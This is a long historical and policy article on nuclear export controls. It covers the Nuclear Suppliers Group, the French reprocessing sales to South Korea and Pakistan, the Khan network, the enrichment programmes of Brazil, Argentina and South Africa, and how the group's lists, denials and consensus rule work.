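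Congress then gave Kissinger a threat to use. The Symington amendment barred American economic and military aid to any country that exported or imported enrichment or reprocessing technology without full-scope safeguards. *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978* (Sarkar, 2019) dates the amendment to 30 June 1976. Pakistan would accept inspectors at the French plant but not at every other nuclear facility, so it would lose its aid if it imported the plant. France received no American aid, so the amendment did not threaten it.

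Kissinger flew to Pakistan in August. He offered its prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, A-7 attack aircraft in return for dropping the plant, and warned him about the aid. Bhutto refused. The Americans also proposed three-way talks with France, but the French prime minister, Jacques Chirac, turned them down. An Indian diplomat in Washington, whose report Sarkar quotes, saw no sign that the trip had achieved anything of substance.

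The sales were hard to stop partly because the French government was divided. Giscard had wanted closer relations with Washington since taking office in 1974, and shared some of its worry about proliferation. Chirac led the Gaullists, many of whom thought that more nuclear-armed states would weaken the superpowers and give France more freedom to act. He also sided with the CEA, which had run nuclear exports almost without supervision and wanted the business. France's share of nuclear plant exports to the non-communist world rose from 5.5% in the late 1960s to 18% in the late 1970s, but reprocessing earned little of this. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a senior French nuclear official, told the Americans in 1975 that there "wasn't much money" in it, and that France would let South Korea cancel if somebody covered SGN's termination costs.

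Giscard therefore preferred the buyer to cancel. The Gaullists would accuse him of taking orders if he cancelled a signed contract at American request. Choi and Lee found that he delayed the Korean project and asked President Ford to get Seoul to cancel. This worked with Park, but Bhutto had no intention of cancelling.

Chirac resigned in late August 1976, and Giscard replaced him with a loyal ally, Raymond Barre. The new foreign minister, Louis de Guiringaud, cared more about proliferation than his predecessor had. On 1 October he told Ford and Kissinger that France wanted its policy to look independent "even though it is coordinated with you", and asked for advance notice of any American statement. Giscard also set up a council on nuclear export policy, whose approval the CEA needed for its foreign contracts. In December 1976 France announced that it would authorise no new sales of reprocessing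 plants.

The announcement applied only to future sales, so it did not cancel the Pakistani contract. For more than a year France looked for a way to make the plant less dangerous, and it proposed a redesign that would leave the plutonium mixed with uranium. General Zia ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in July 1977, rejected it. In August 1977 Congress passed the Glenn amendment, which kept one section of the aid law covering enrichment and added another covering reprocessing. France quietly withdrew in the summer of 1978. In September the United States was still pressing for a public statement that the project was over (State Department's *Next Steps on Pakistan Reprocessing Deal* (1978)). French engineers were still working at Chashma in November, while France tried to avoid a confrontation until it knew whether Zia would have Bhutto executed (State Department's *Pakistan Reprocessing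 Plant* (1978)).

South Korea moved faster than Pakistan because it had much more to lose. American troops defended it, American loans and fuel supported its power programme, and its next reactor needed Canada's signature by a set date. The United States was mostly offering Pakistan new benefits, such as aircraft, and the aid Washington could withdraw mattered much less to Bhutto than the threat he saw in India. Cleary reviews the wider record in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* and concludes that optimism about America's power to dissuade such buyers is misplaced. South Korea is a success, but few buyers have depended so heavily on the United States.

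France was harder to threaten than either buyer, so Washington relied more on inducements. In late 1975, French officials were asking for help with ballistic missiles and for a powerful American computer. Sarkar describes American policy towards Paris as a series of quid pro quo bargains. A review of her article, H-Diplo's *Article Review 942* (2020), suggested that "nuclear bribery" might be just as accurate. The timing is consistent with such a bargain, but the requests that Choi and Lee cite are not a written agreement to trade missile help for a cancelled plant.

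### What the London meetings added

Historians disagree about how much credit the suppliers' group deserves. Choi and Lee argue that the guidelines of November 1975 strengthened the alliance between Ford and Giscard. They also argue that Giscard, who was now responsible for judging whether a sale was too risky, used that authority against South Korea. Yu (2016), in *Park Chung-hee's Nuclear Development Program and the U.S. Foreign Policy*, gives more weight to Canada's early pressure and to Sneider's skill in letting Park retreat without humiliation. Yu also finds that the meetings could not produce the consensus Washington wanted.

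The Pakistani case supports Yu. Four months after the text of the guidelines was finished, the same French president let the Chashma safeguards agreement go ahead, and his foreign minister cited the London principles in its defence. Since the guidelines permitted the sale to Pakistan, they cannot have been what stopped the sale to South Korea. Lodal and Elliott had noticed the awkwardness in July 1975, when France and West Germany were arguing in London for looser controls on reprocessing exports than the United States meant to impose on Seoul. As the National Security Archive notes, the group left the Pakistani deal to talks between the governments concerned.

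The meetings helped indirectly. American officials first got confirmation of both French sales from a French diplomat, Xavier de Nazelle, during the talks about setting up the group. Canadian and American delegates shared information about South Korea at a London session, and Goldschmidt's hint about termination costs came up in the same round of diplomacy. Giscard's export council later had the job of bringing French policy into line with the guidelines, which gave him an agreed international standard to use against the CEA. None of this would have forced a buyer to cancel, but it helped suppliers act together once American pressure had worked, and it probably made the French decision of December 1976 easier to defend at home.

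### Pakistan's other route

By the time France withdrew, SGN had handed over much of the design for the Chashma plant, but not enough for Pakistan to finish it. Later histories usually say SGN had handed over most of the design, though the exact share is uncertain. In September 1978 a member of Giscard's staff told the US embassy that Pakistan was determined to complete the plant and was looking for another country to supply the technology (US Embassy Paris' *Elysée Views on Reprocessing Issues* (1978)). Pakistan found no country willing to replace France, and it had no uninspected source of plutonium until it started its own reactor at Khushab in 1998.

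Pakistan did not need the plutonium to build a bomb, because it had been working on enrichment since the mid-1970s. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco. He took centrifuge designs home at the end of 1975, when the French sale was still going ahead. The cancellation therefore did not push Pakistan into enrichment, although Washington learned of the enrichment project after the reprocessing one. Once the sale was cancelled, enrichment was the only route to a bomb that Pakistan was still making progress on.

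Besides the stolen designs, Khan needed special metals, electrical equipment and machine tools, which his agents ordered from ordinary manufacturers in Europe and North America. Many were dual-use goods that no trigger list covered. The American government, preoccupied with the French plant, realised only in 1978 how quickly the centrifuge project was advancing (National Security Archive). Late that year it joined Britain in a secret campaign to persuade other governments to block the purchases (National Security Archive (2011)).

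Their campaign could delay Khan but not stop him, because he needed thousands of centrifuge parts and could try another company when one refused. The reprocessing plant at Chashma, by contrast, had depended on a single supplier, SGN, which could not build it without French approval, so one decision by the French government was enough to stop it.

In 1979 the Carter administration cut off aid to Pakistan after finding that its secret enrichment plant violated the Symington amendment. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) describes the administration's effort to reverse the programme as unsuccessful. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States eased the pressure because it wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

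Khan had by then turned his purchasing network into a sales business. Iran began buying centrifuge drawings and parts from it in 1987. Iran's first production centrifuge, the IR-1, was a copy of a Pakistani machine that Khan had based on the designs he took from Urenco. North Korea received centrifuges and designs. Libya ordered a complete enrichment plant in the late 1990s and also received drawings for a bomb. The network had some of Libya's parts made in Malaysia and shipped them through Dubai. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In October 2003 American and allied authorities intercepted a cargo of parts bound for Libya, which renounced its weapons programme two months later. Khan confessed in 2004 to selling nuclear secrets to all three countries, later retracted the confession, and left house arrest in 2009 (The Express Tribune).

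## What did Brazil, Argentina and South Africa build after suppliers refused?

Brazil, Argentina and South Africa each built their own enrichment plants while they were outside the NPT. Critics of export controls have used programmes like these as evidence that refusing to sell a technology drives the buyer to make it, but Brazil and South Africa had set out to enrich uranium before suppliers refused them. The dates do fit the critics' argument in Argentina's case. *Parallel Power Play* (Dunlap, 2017), a history of the Argentine and Brazilian programmes, quotes the American engineer Chauncey Starr, who wrote in 1984 that a 1978 US export law had apparently stimulated other countries to plan enrichment and reprocessing plants, and cited Argentina as an example.

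### Brazil's German deal and its secret centrifuges

In the 1950s Brazil bought three centrifuges from West Germany, despite American opposition. In 1967 its military government adopted a plan to acquire every stage of the fuel cycle. Patti's *Origins and Evolution of the Brazilian Nuclear Program (1947-2011)* reports that the National Security Council agreed that year that Brazil would join the NPT only if it could keep the right to peaceful nuclear explosions. Several ministers also wanted to keep the option of using nuclear energy for security.

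Competition with Argentina added urgency. In April 1974, a month before India's test, Brazil's foreign minister, Antonio Azeredo da Silveira, advised President Ernesto Geisel to look for an enrichment partner in Europe. In his memorandum, he pointed out that Argentina already had a power reactor producing 150 kilograms of plutonium a year. That July the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing long-term contracts to enrich uranium for foreign customers, so Brazil could no longer count on American fuel for the reactors it was planning. Sarkar calls the commission's decision commercial, while Dunlap connects it with the Indian test.

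On 27 June 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with at least eight reactors, an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant, all under IAEA safeguards. Patti describes it as the largest transfer of technology an industrialised country had ever promised an industrialising one. The United States had sent a delegation to the negotiations in April. It did not stop the sale, but it won a stricter inspection clause, under which safeguards would for twenty years also cover any plant Brazil built using the same process as a German-supplied one.

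Washington kept trying after Jimmy Carter won the 1976 election. In December, a West German official, Hans Lautenschlager, told the US ambassador that the agreement could not be changed but that something had to be done about Carter's concerns. West Germany went ahead with the export licences the following April. Sarkar argues that the United States had few inducements to offer West Germany. Demand for reactors was falling at home, and German firms had raised their share of nuclear plant exports to the non-communist world from 7.5% in the late 1960s to 20% in the late 1970s. Brazil eventually gave up the reprocessing plant under American pressure and during a financial crisis.

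Urenco's refusal mattered more. Brazil wanted its centrifuges, but a sale needed the consent of the British, Dutch and West German governments, and the Dutch withheld theirs. West Germany instead offered its own "jet nozzle" process, which forces uranium gas, mixed with a lighter gas, round a tight curve at high speed. The heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards, and a blade splits the stream. The process needed a lot of electricity, and nobody had used it on an industrial scale. Many Brazilian physicists opposed the choice, and in 1978 the Senate opened an inquiry into the agreement. The process never worked commercially, and the partners dissolved the contracts in 1988. Brazil has completed one of the eight reactors.

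West Germany also would not transfer the technology for making uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns into a gas when heated. Every enrichment process that Brazil was considering needed it. France and Britain would transfer the technology only if Brazil accepted full-scope safeguards. Patti identifies this gap in West German supply as the immediate reason for the secret programme that Geisel authorised in late 1978.

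Each of Brazil's armed services had its own project. The army chose graphite reactors suited to producing plutonium and the air force worked on laser enrichment, but Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that only the navy's centrifuges succeeded. The navy wanted fuel for a nuclear-powered submarine. Its engineers, led by Othon Pinheiro da Silva, built their first centrifuge in 1981, enriched a few milligrams of uranium in 1982 and had nine machines running by 1984. President José Sarney announced the enrichment in September 1987. By then the laboratory had reportedly made several kilograms of uranium at 1.2%, according to NTI's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions*. With 0.3% tails, a kilogram at that level takes about half an SWU, so the whole stock took a few SWU, while a simple bomb needs thousands. A pilot plant opened in 1988 at Aramar, near São Paulo.

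As a side effect of the Dutch veto, the twenty-year inspection clause did not cover centrifuges that Brazil developed itself. West Germany had sold Brazil the jet nozzle, so the clause covered copies of that instead.

Brazil had considerable foreign help with the technology it called its own. The navy's engineers took apart the German centrifuges from the 1950s. Othon later admitted that Brazil had lied to German and Italian suppliers about what their parts were for, and some French components came in the diplomatic bag. In December 1982 the head of the nuclear commission went to China to buy enriched uranium. The Wilson Center's *Brazilian Nuclear Cooperation with the People's Republic of China* reports that former officials remember the material as highly enriched, though they disagree about whether it was weapons-grade. One of them claimed that Sarney's announcement was a bluff and that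 Brazil's only enriched uranium was Chinese, which is hard to reconcile with the centrifuges already running in São Paulo. The Chinese uranium later found at Aramar was enriched to only 4.3%.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the programme's cost, because Brazil's government paid for much of the enrichment work from secret bank accounts. As late as February 1985, a top-secret paper listed "nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes" among the programme's aims. Sarney's government merged the secret programme with the inspected civilian one in 1989. In September 1990 his successor, Fernando Collor de Mello, publicly sealed the shafts the air force had dug for a nuclear test, and renounced peaceful nuclear explosions at the United Nations. The Carnegie Endowment says neither of the navy's enrichment plants is believed to have produced weapons-grade uranium.

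### Argentina's plant at Pilcaniyeu

Argentina had built its nuclear power programme on natural uranium because its planners thought enrichment was beyond a country like theirs. It still needed enriched uranium for five small research reactors, which ran on American fuel, and for a reactor it had agreed in 1977 to build in Peru.

On 10 March 1978 President Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports. Argentina would not accept them, and the American supply ended. On 14 June officials at CNEA, the Argentine atomic energy commission, proposed a secret enrichment plant to the commission's president, the naval officer Carlos Castro Madero. They signed the plant's founding document on 2 August.

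The Argentines chose gaseous diffusion, the oldest industrial method of enrichment. A pump pushes uranium hexafluoride gas against a porous membrane, and molecules containing uranium-235 pass through slightly more often because they are slightly lighter. Each pass enriches the gas very little, so it has to go through hundreds or thousands of stages. The United States had declassified much of the theory but not the design of the membranes or the compressor seals, so the Argentines had to work these out for themselves.

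Argentina's small test plant near Bariloche enriched its first gram of uranium in February 1981. The next stage was a full-sized test unit at Pilcaniyeu. Its operations chief, Eduardo Santos, wrote in his calendar in January 1983 that it was "leaking like a sieve", and at its first trial six months later that "everything breaks". On 18 November a final run reached 0.781% uranium-235, compared with a target of 0.80% and the 0.711% found in natural uranium. Castro Madero announced the same day that Argentina could enrich uranium. The CIA's *Implications of Argentina's Uranium Enrichment Capability* (1983) suggested that the nuclear officials wanted to convince Raúl Alfonsín, the civilian president about to take office, that he needed to keep funding them.

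Castro Madero said the finished plant would produce 500 kilograms of uranium a year, enriched to 20%. That is about 19,000 separative work units (SWU), close to the top of the range in the CIA's *Argentina* (1985). In theory, that was enough for one to four simple bombs a year. But the plant would have needed about 700 stages beyond the 1,840 planned to reach weapons grade in a single pass. The CIA expected technical problems to delay significant production until the late 1980s.

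Argentina described the plant as a purely national achievement. The CIA reported that the company building it had bought equipment and materials in Western Europe through dummy firms. Argentina also bought some uranium and heavy water from China in 1982 and 1983.

Published accounts give no total cost for Pilcaniyeu, but a related purchase gives some idea of what Argentina would pay to avoid inspection. Canada had been willing to sell Argentina a reactor and a heavy-water plant together for what West Germany charged for a reactor alone. Canada wanted tighter safeguards, so Argentina bought the German reactor and ordered the heavy-water plant from a Swiss firm that accepted inspection of that plant only. Dunlap puts the Swiss contract at $640 million and the final bill at around $1 billion, three times the original estimate. The plant began production in 1994. Part of the overrun came from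 Argentina's late payments and mistaken estimates rather than from Canadian policy.

Argentina did some work on weapons. Dunlap cites a newspaper investigation that found that General Leopoldo Galtieri, who led the country into the Falklands war, had ordered engineers to design a laboratory for plutonium metal, probably between 1980 and 1982. In 1985 the CIA had no evidence that Argentina intended to build a bomb. Alfonsín's government kept the enrichment plant but had little money for it. World Nuclear News' *Argentina celebrates enrichment plant reactivation* says the plant operated until 1989, while the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Argentina halts operations of the Pilcaniyeu enrichment facility* (2018) dates its shutdown to 1996.

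### South Africa's plant and its bombs

South Africa started earlier than Brazil and Argentina and got further. In July 1970 its government announced that its scientists had developed a new way to enrich uranium. Its pilot plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria, was complete by 1975 and began making highly enriched uranium in 1978.

The process sends uranium gas mixed with hydrogen into a narrow vortex tube at high speed. The gas spirals along the tube, and the heavier molecules move towards the wall. The principle is close to that of the jet nozzle, which Erwin Becker had developed at Karlsruhe in West Germany. South Africa called the process its own, but the German firm STEAG, which held rights to Becker's method, worked with the South Africans in the early 1970s, and historians still disagree about how much know-how it passed on. If the German contribution was large, South Africa's programme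 was partly the result of foreign assistance. The two related processes fared very differently because South Africa wanted only a small amount of highly enriched uranium and could accept a plant that wasted electricity, whereas Brazil needed reasonably priced fuel for power stations.

The United States had supplied South Africa's SAFARI-1 research reactor and its highly enriched fuel, but it stopped sending the fuel in the mid-1970s, when the Valindaba plant was already built or nearly finished. The 1978 law then threatened the fuel supply for two French-built power reactors at Koeberg. South Africa got around the law through two American brokers, who bought uranium and sent it to France for processing. The State Department knew about the deal in 1982 and did not discourage it. An accident in 1979 stopped the Valindaba plant for almost two years, after which the plant supplied all of SAFARI-1's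 fuel.

The enrichment plant also supplied the material for bombs. A 1985 estimate put its capacity at 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in March 1993 that South Africa had decided in 1974 to build a small deterrent and had completed six of seven planned bombs. He put the cost at around 800 million rand, about $250 million at the time. De Klerk took office in September 1989, closed the plant on 1 February 1990 and had the bombs dismantled before South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991.

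### Did the refusals cause the programmes?

| | First steps towards enrichment | Main refusals | First results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | German centrifuges bought in the 1950s; fuel-cycle plan of 1967 | Urenco centrifuges, 1975; uranium hexafluoride technology, by 1978 | Milligrams, 1982 |
| Argentina | Secret project proposed, June 1978 | American reactor fuel, March 1978 | One gram, 1981 |
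| South Africa | New process announced, July 1970 | American reactor fuel, mid-1970s | Highly enriched uranium, 1978 |

South Africa is the weakest case for the claim, since the process, the plant and the decision to build weapons all came before the fuel supply stopped or at about the same time. Its leaders said they built weapons for security, because they feared Soviet influence in southern Africa and could not expect foreign allies to defend an apartheid government. The fuel cut gave them another use for the plant.

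The refusals led Brazil to pursue enrichment in secret. The government had wanted enrichment for years and was prepared to buy the technology openly, with inspectors, until its suppliers withheld the parts it most needed. Brazil could have obtained uranium hexafluoride technology from France or Britain by accepting full-scope safeguards, but it chose secrecy, partly out of fear of Argentina. Some in the military thought that being able to match an Argentine bomb would deter Argentina from building one, and Argentina was about ten years ahead, according to an estimate given by NTI.

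Of the three countries, Argentina comes closest to having a programme that denial provoked. It had no enrichment project until three months after the American law. But its military government had already wanted independence from foreign suppliers. In 1976, Castro Madero announced plans for heavy-water plants to end Argentina's dependence on them, as the New Zealand Press Association's *Argentina to refine uranium* reported. Enrichment was also not the only way to replace American fuel, because by 1985 the Soviet Union had delivered the uranium for Peru's reactor and Argentina expected Soviet fuel for one of its own. The CIA concluded that prestige had driven the nuclear programme more than any need for energy or weapons. Most likely, the cut-off led a government that already wanted self-sufficiency to build an enrichment plant, and gave the plant's supporters a respectable argument for it.

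Military rule made secrecy and generous funding easier in both Brazil and Argentina. It does not fully explain their enrichment programs, because Argentina's elected government and Sarney's civilian government in Brazil both kept their enrichment plants. Civilian leaders did give up the secrecy and, in Brazil's case, the preparations for a nuclear explosion.

### What denial did to time, cost and scale

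Despite the refusals, Brazil and Argentina each enriched a tiny sample within about three years of starting, but reaching a useful scale took far longer. Brazil began building an industrial enrichment plant only in 2004, 29 years after the German agreement, and Argentina never became a significant producer. Shortage of money explains much of this, since both countries had severe debt crises in the 1980s. But denial works by adding to that strain, because a government that cannot buy a proven plant must pay for the failures of an unproven one and is more likely to run out of money or patience before it succeeds.

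The suppliers' refusals also pushed two of the three states towards poorer technology. Brazil spent years on the jet nozzle process, and Argentina took up gaseous diffusion when centrifuges already needed only about a tenth as much electricity. Inefficient enrichment is a serious problem for a company selling reactor fuel, but South Africa's plant showed that it matters much less to a government that wants a few bombs.

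By refusing, suppliers also gave up inspection rights. A centrifuge plant sold to Brazil in 1975 would have been larger and come sooner than what Brazil built itself, but inspectors would have had a right to visit it and any copies. Instead, Brazil's navy and Argentina's CNEA built small plants that no inspector could enter for years. Whether refusing was safer depends on whether Brazil would have kept to its safeguards agreement once it had a large plant. Suppliers had good reason to doubt that it would, because in 1975 its government was still insisting on a right to carry out nuclear explosions.

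### From rivalry to joint inspection

Argentina and Brazil reduced the danger of their unsafeguarded plants by showing them to each other. Argentina told the Brazilian government about Pilcaniyeu before announcing it in 1983, and Brazil publicly congratulated Argentina. Privately, some Brazilian officers used the news to argue for more research outside safeguards. Relations improved after Brazil returned to civilian rule in 1985. Sarney visited Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Alfonsín attended the opening of Aramar in 1988.

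In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear material. That December both countries signed an agreement with ABACC and the IAEA that placed all their nuclear material under safeguards. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The agreement came before the suppliers' group made full-scope safeguards a condition of sale in 1992, but the United States and Germany already required them. The prospect of buying reactors and fuel again probably helped persuade the two countries to sign, as did their growing trust in each other. Suppliers' refusals may have done more to encourage them to accept inspection than to hinder enrichment.

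Neither Argentina nor Brazil gave up enrichment. Argentina announced in 2006 that it would revive its enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. In 2014 its planning minister told a meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in Buenos Aires that the plant would restart within five weeks, after an investment of $27 million (MercoPress (2014)). It reopened in 2015. By 2018 the government had suspended operations without formally closing the plant, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials no longer considered it operational. No restart has been reported since.

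Brazil's navy still makes the centrifuges for the civilian enrichment plant at Resende. The plant added its tenth group of centrifuges in 2022, but Brazil still imports enriched uranium. The submarine that first justified the work is under construction and expected to launch in 2037, almost sixty years after the navy began that work. Its reactor is designed for uranium enriched to just under 20%, and Brazil and the IAEA have not yet agreed on how inspectors will account for fuel aboard a warship.

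## How do the lists, denial notices and consensus rule work?

The group has two sets of guidelines, which the IAEA publishes as INFCIRC/254. Part 1 governs the trigger list, and Part 2 governs the dual-use list. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the current versions, Revision 15 of Part 1 and Revision 13 of Part 2, came out on 21 April 2026. Neither has the force of law. Each member undertakes to apply the guidelines through its own export law, and exporters are legally bound only by that law.

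### The two lists

The trigger list still uses the NPT's test, which covers items "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material. The list includes nuclear material, reactors, and plants for enrichment, reprocessing, fuel fabrication, uranium conversion and heavy water production, along with their main parts.

Reactor coolant pumps show how the test works. The list covers only pumps especially designed or prepared to circulate the primary coolant, the fluid that carries heat away from the reactor core. An ordinary factory pump is not on the list, even if it moves the same amount of water at the same pressure. The IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), which reproduces an earlier revision of Part 1, gives some typical features of the listed pumps, such as elaborate seals and certification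 to an American engineering code for nuclear components.

That test is useless for dual-use goods, because their makers designed them for ordinary industry. The dual-use list relies on measurements instead. One entry covers mandrels, the cylindrical forms over which a machine shapes metal tubes, including the thin-walled rotors that spin inside centrifuges. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Revised to Reflect Nuclear Group Changes*, a trade-law newsletter, the American version of the list now covers rotor-making mandrels with internal diameters between 75 and 750 millimetres. Exporters and customs officers can quickly check goods against a numerical limit, but buyers can also use it to specify an order that falls just outside the list.

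Both lists also cover know-how and software. When a government approves the export of a dual-use machine, the approval also covers the minimum information the customer needs to install, run, maintain and repair it, but not the information needed to build another. The exporter may also supply the machine's software, but not its source code. Neither part of the guidelines controls basic scientific research or information already in the public domain.

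### One order and two governments

Suppose a gas-cylinder maker in a country outside the group orders a flow-forming machine from a company in a member state. The machine presses rollers against a spinning metal tube to thin its wall. Flow-forming machines are on the dual-use list because they can also make centrifuge rotors, so the company applies to its government for an export licence.

In the United States, this application would go to the Commerce Department. Applications for trigger-list equipment and material go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and those for nuclear know-how go to the Department of Energy, according to the NRC's leaflet *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Other members have their own arrangements.

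The officials then follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023). Before approving the sale, they should have the customer state what the machine is for and where it will operate. They should also get an explicit assurance that neither the machine nor any copy of it will be used for a nuclear explosive or in any unsafeguarded part of the fuel cycle. If the customer's country does not adhere to the guidelines, they should secure the right to be asked before anyone resells the machine abroad.

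Paragraph 4 sets out nine factors for officials to weigh. Four concern the customer's country:

- whether it belongs to the NPT or a similar treaty and has full-scope safeguards
- if it belongs to no such treaty, whether it has or is building nuclear plants that inspectors cannot enter
- whether its government supports non-proliferation and keeps its obligations
- whether its export controls are good enough to prevent an improper resale.

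The other five concern the order and the customer:

- whether the machine suits the stated purpose, and the purpose suits the customer
- whether the machine would help to build or run an enrichment or reprocessing plant
- whether the customer has bought goods secretly or illegally
- whether a government has refused the customer before, or the customer has diverted an earlier purchase
- whether terrorists might get hold of the machine.

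The guidelines do not rank or weight these factors. Officials should refuse when the risk of diversion is "unacceptable", so two careful governments could reach different decisions on the same order.

Suppose the machine is far more precise than gas cylinders require, and the delivery address belongs to a trading company. The officials refuse the licence, and their government sends the other members a denial notification.

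A month later, the customer orders a similar machine from a company in a second member state. The second government has the denial notification, without which the order might look routine. Under the no-undercut commitment, it may not approve the sale without first consulting the government that refused. The first government can explain its suspicions, as far as its intelligence services allow, and the second is then free to approve the sale. If it also refuses, paragraph 6 of Part 1 applies, under which suppliers should be especially restrained in selling sensitive technology to a state whose firms are the subject of active denials from more than one member.

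The commitment, like the Zangger Committee's shared conditions of supply, addresses the commercial worry that refusing a sale is pointless if a competitor will take the order. A competitor can still take the order after consultation, but it will know about the refusal and have to justify itself to the government that refused.

The published guidelines set no expiry date for denials. The word "active" in paragraph 6 implies that some denials lapse or that governments withdraw them. European Union (EU) law provides a benchmark by requiring its 27 member states to review each dual-use denial within three years and then revoke, amend or renew it.

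The notification procedure of 1992 covers only the dual-use list. The group's other exports follow looser rules, at least in the published texts:

| Type of export | After a member refuses | Before another member sells |
|---|---|---|
| On the dual-use list | It notifies the other members | The second member must consult the one that refused |
| On neither list, but possibly meant for a bomb | The guidelines encourage it to share the refusal | No stated duty to consult |
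| On the trigger list | No general notification procedure | Members consult on sensitive cases as each sees fit |

The middle row of the table refers to the "catch-all" rule of 2004. Suppose the second company offers a machine that falls just short of the listed specifications. Its government should still require a licence if the machine is, or may be, intended for a "nuclear explosive activity". The Nuclear Suppliers Group defines that term as work on a nuclear explosive or its components, which does not include enrichment by itself. Read strictly, the rule would not cover an unlisted machine bound for an uninspected centrifuge plant unless officials suspected that the plant was part of a weapons programme. The words "may be" give officials some discretion, since an uninspected centrifuge plant is suspicious in itself.

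None of this helps if the second company is in a country outside the group, as the Malaysian maker of Khan's centrifuge parts was.

### What consensus governs

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's members meet once a year in a plenary, which decides everything by consensus. Maletta and colleagues note that this includes procedural and administrative questions as well as changes to the lists. Most of the work takes place before the plenary. A Technical Experts Group drafts entries for new equipment and considers dropping items that have become too widely available to control. Its proposals go to the Consultative Group, the main working body, and then to the plenary.

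In 2025, for example, the plenary changed the entry on turboexpanders, machines that cool a gas by letting it expand. It lowered the entry's range of outlet temperatures to match how the machines operate and added helium to the gases covered. A more thorough review of both lists, from 2010 to 2013, led to 54 amendments. Members can also make decisions between meetings through a "silent approval" procedure.

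Agreement in the plenary does not change any country's law. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines* page, the group posts changes on its website each year but sends them to the IAEA for official publication only every three years. Some governments act on the website notice, while others wait for the IAEA to publish. Legislation can then add more delay. Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Understandings Reached at the 2005, 2012, and 2013 Nuclear Suppliers* reproduces a US Commerce Department notice that put decisions from 2005, 2009, 2012 and 2013 into effect in a single rule, at least eight years after the oldest was made. Reaching consensus therefore accounts for only part of the delay, and in the US case probably the smaller part.

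Consensus causes more serious difficulty when members disagree about policy. Any member can keep an outdated rule in place, as France did over full-scope safeguards in the 1970s. Every member must also consent to admitting a new member or granting an exemption that the guidelines do not already allow. India obtained an exemption in 2008 but has not been admitted. A state outside the group can still declare that it will follow the guidelines, and six have done so: India, Israel, Jordan, Namibia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration gives them no rights in the group, and the group does not check whether they keep to it.

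Maletta and colleagues argue that abandoning consensus would make members' practices diverge further, because the guidelines are not binding. A government that lost a vote could decline to apply the result. They add that a larger body, such as one under the United Nations, would presumably also work by consensus and would be slower. The argument about divergence is persuasive as long as the guidelines remain voluntary. It is a weaker defence of requiring unanimity on every question, since a majority could safely settle procedural matters without asking any government to change its export policy.

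### Russia's fuel for Tarapur

The group has no formal secretariat and no general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes the documents and keeps the records, the United States runs the information-sharing system, and Germany hosts the public website. The group has no "mechanism for limiting supply" and takes no collective decisions on licences, according to its official history, which the IAEA circulated. Members should have penalties in national law for exporters that break the rules, but the guidelines set no penalties for a government that disregards them. If the IAEA's board finds that a buyer has broken its safeguards agreement, the group should hold an extraordinary plenary within a month, but it has no equivalent procedure for a supplier.

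The consequences became clear when Russia sold fuel for India's Tarapur power station. Tarapur has two American-built reactors that run on enriched uranium and were under IAEA safeguards. But India kept other nuclear facilities closed to inspectors, so members were not supposed to supply the reactors with fuel under the 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards.

In 2000 Russia agreed to do so anyway. It relied on the exception in paragraph 4(b) of Part 1, which permits sales "deemed essential for the safe operation of existing facilities", provided those facilities are under safeguards. The safety argument was weak, because a reactor short of fuel can shut down. When members discussed the sale that December, nearly all considered it inconsistent with Russia's commitments. Russia delivered the fuel in 2001, and the group took no action beyond objecting.

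Paragraph 4(b) does not specify who decides whether a sale is essential for safety, so in practice the supplier does. The supplier should inform the other members and consult them "if appropriate". Most of the other members thought Russia was breaking the guidelines, but they could not overrule it. The consensus rule, which was meant to protect members from being outvoted, required Russia's consent for any collective decision against the sale.

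Stewart mentions an earlier dispute of this kind, in 1994, over Russia's supply of enriched uranium and a nuclear power plant to India. Russia defended the plant, at Kudankulam, by pointing to an agreement it had signed with India in 1988. The full-scope safeguards rule exempts agreements made on or before 3 April 1992. This argument was stronger than the one for Tarapur because the exemption depends on a date, not on the supplier's judgement.

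The objections to the Tarapur sale may have had some effect. In 2004 Russia turned down an Indian request for more fuel, citing the group's rules. But in 2006 it invoked the safety exception again and agreed to send another shipment.

### Criticisms and defences

Critics outside the group object that it writes rules in private and then urges everyone to follow them. Members answer that confidentiality allows frank discussion and makes consensus easier, and that they publish the resulting guidelines and lists. Secrecy is easy to justify for individual cases, because publishing a denial would warn the customer and might reveal how the government learned of the customer's plans.

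The case for withholding totals is much weaker. The group neither collects nor publishes figures on how many licences its members approve or refuse. According to its official history, members have refused listed items to few NPT parties, and almost all refusals involved states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Outsiders cannot check either claim. The EU does publish totals, though not separately for nuclear goods. According to Maletta and colleagues, EU governments refused 813 licences for dual-use goods of all kinds in 2022, for goods worth 0.04% of the EU's exports to the rest of the world. That fits the group's claim that refusals are rare, but it cannot show whether members consult one another as they have promised.

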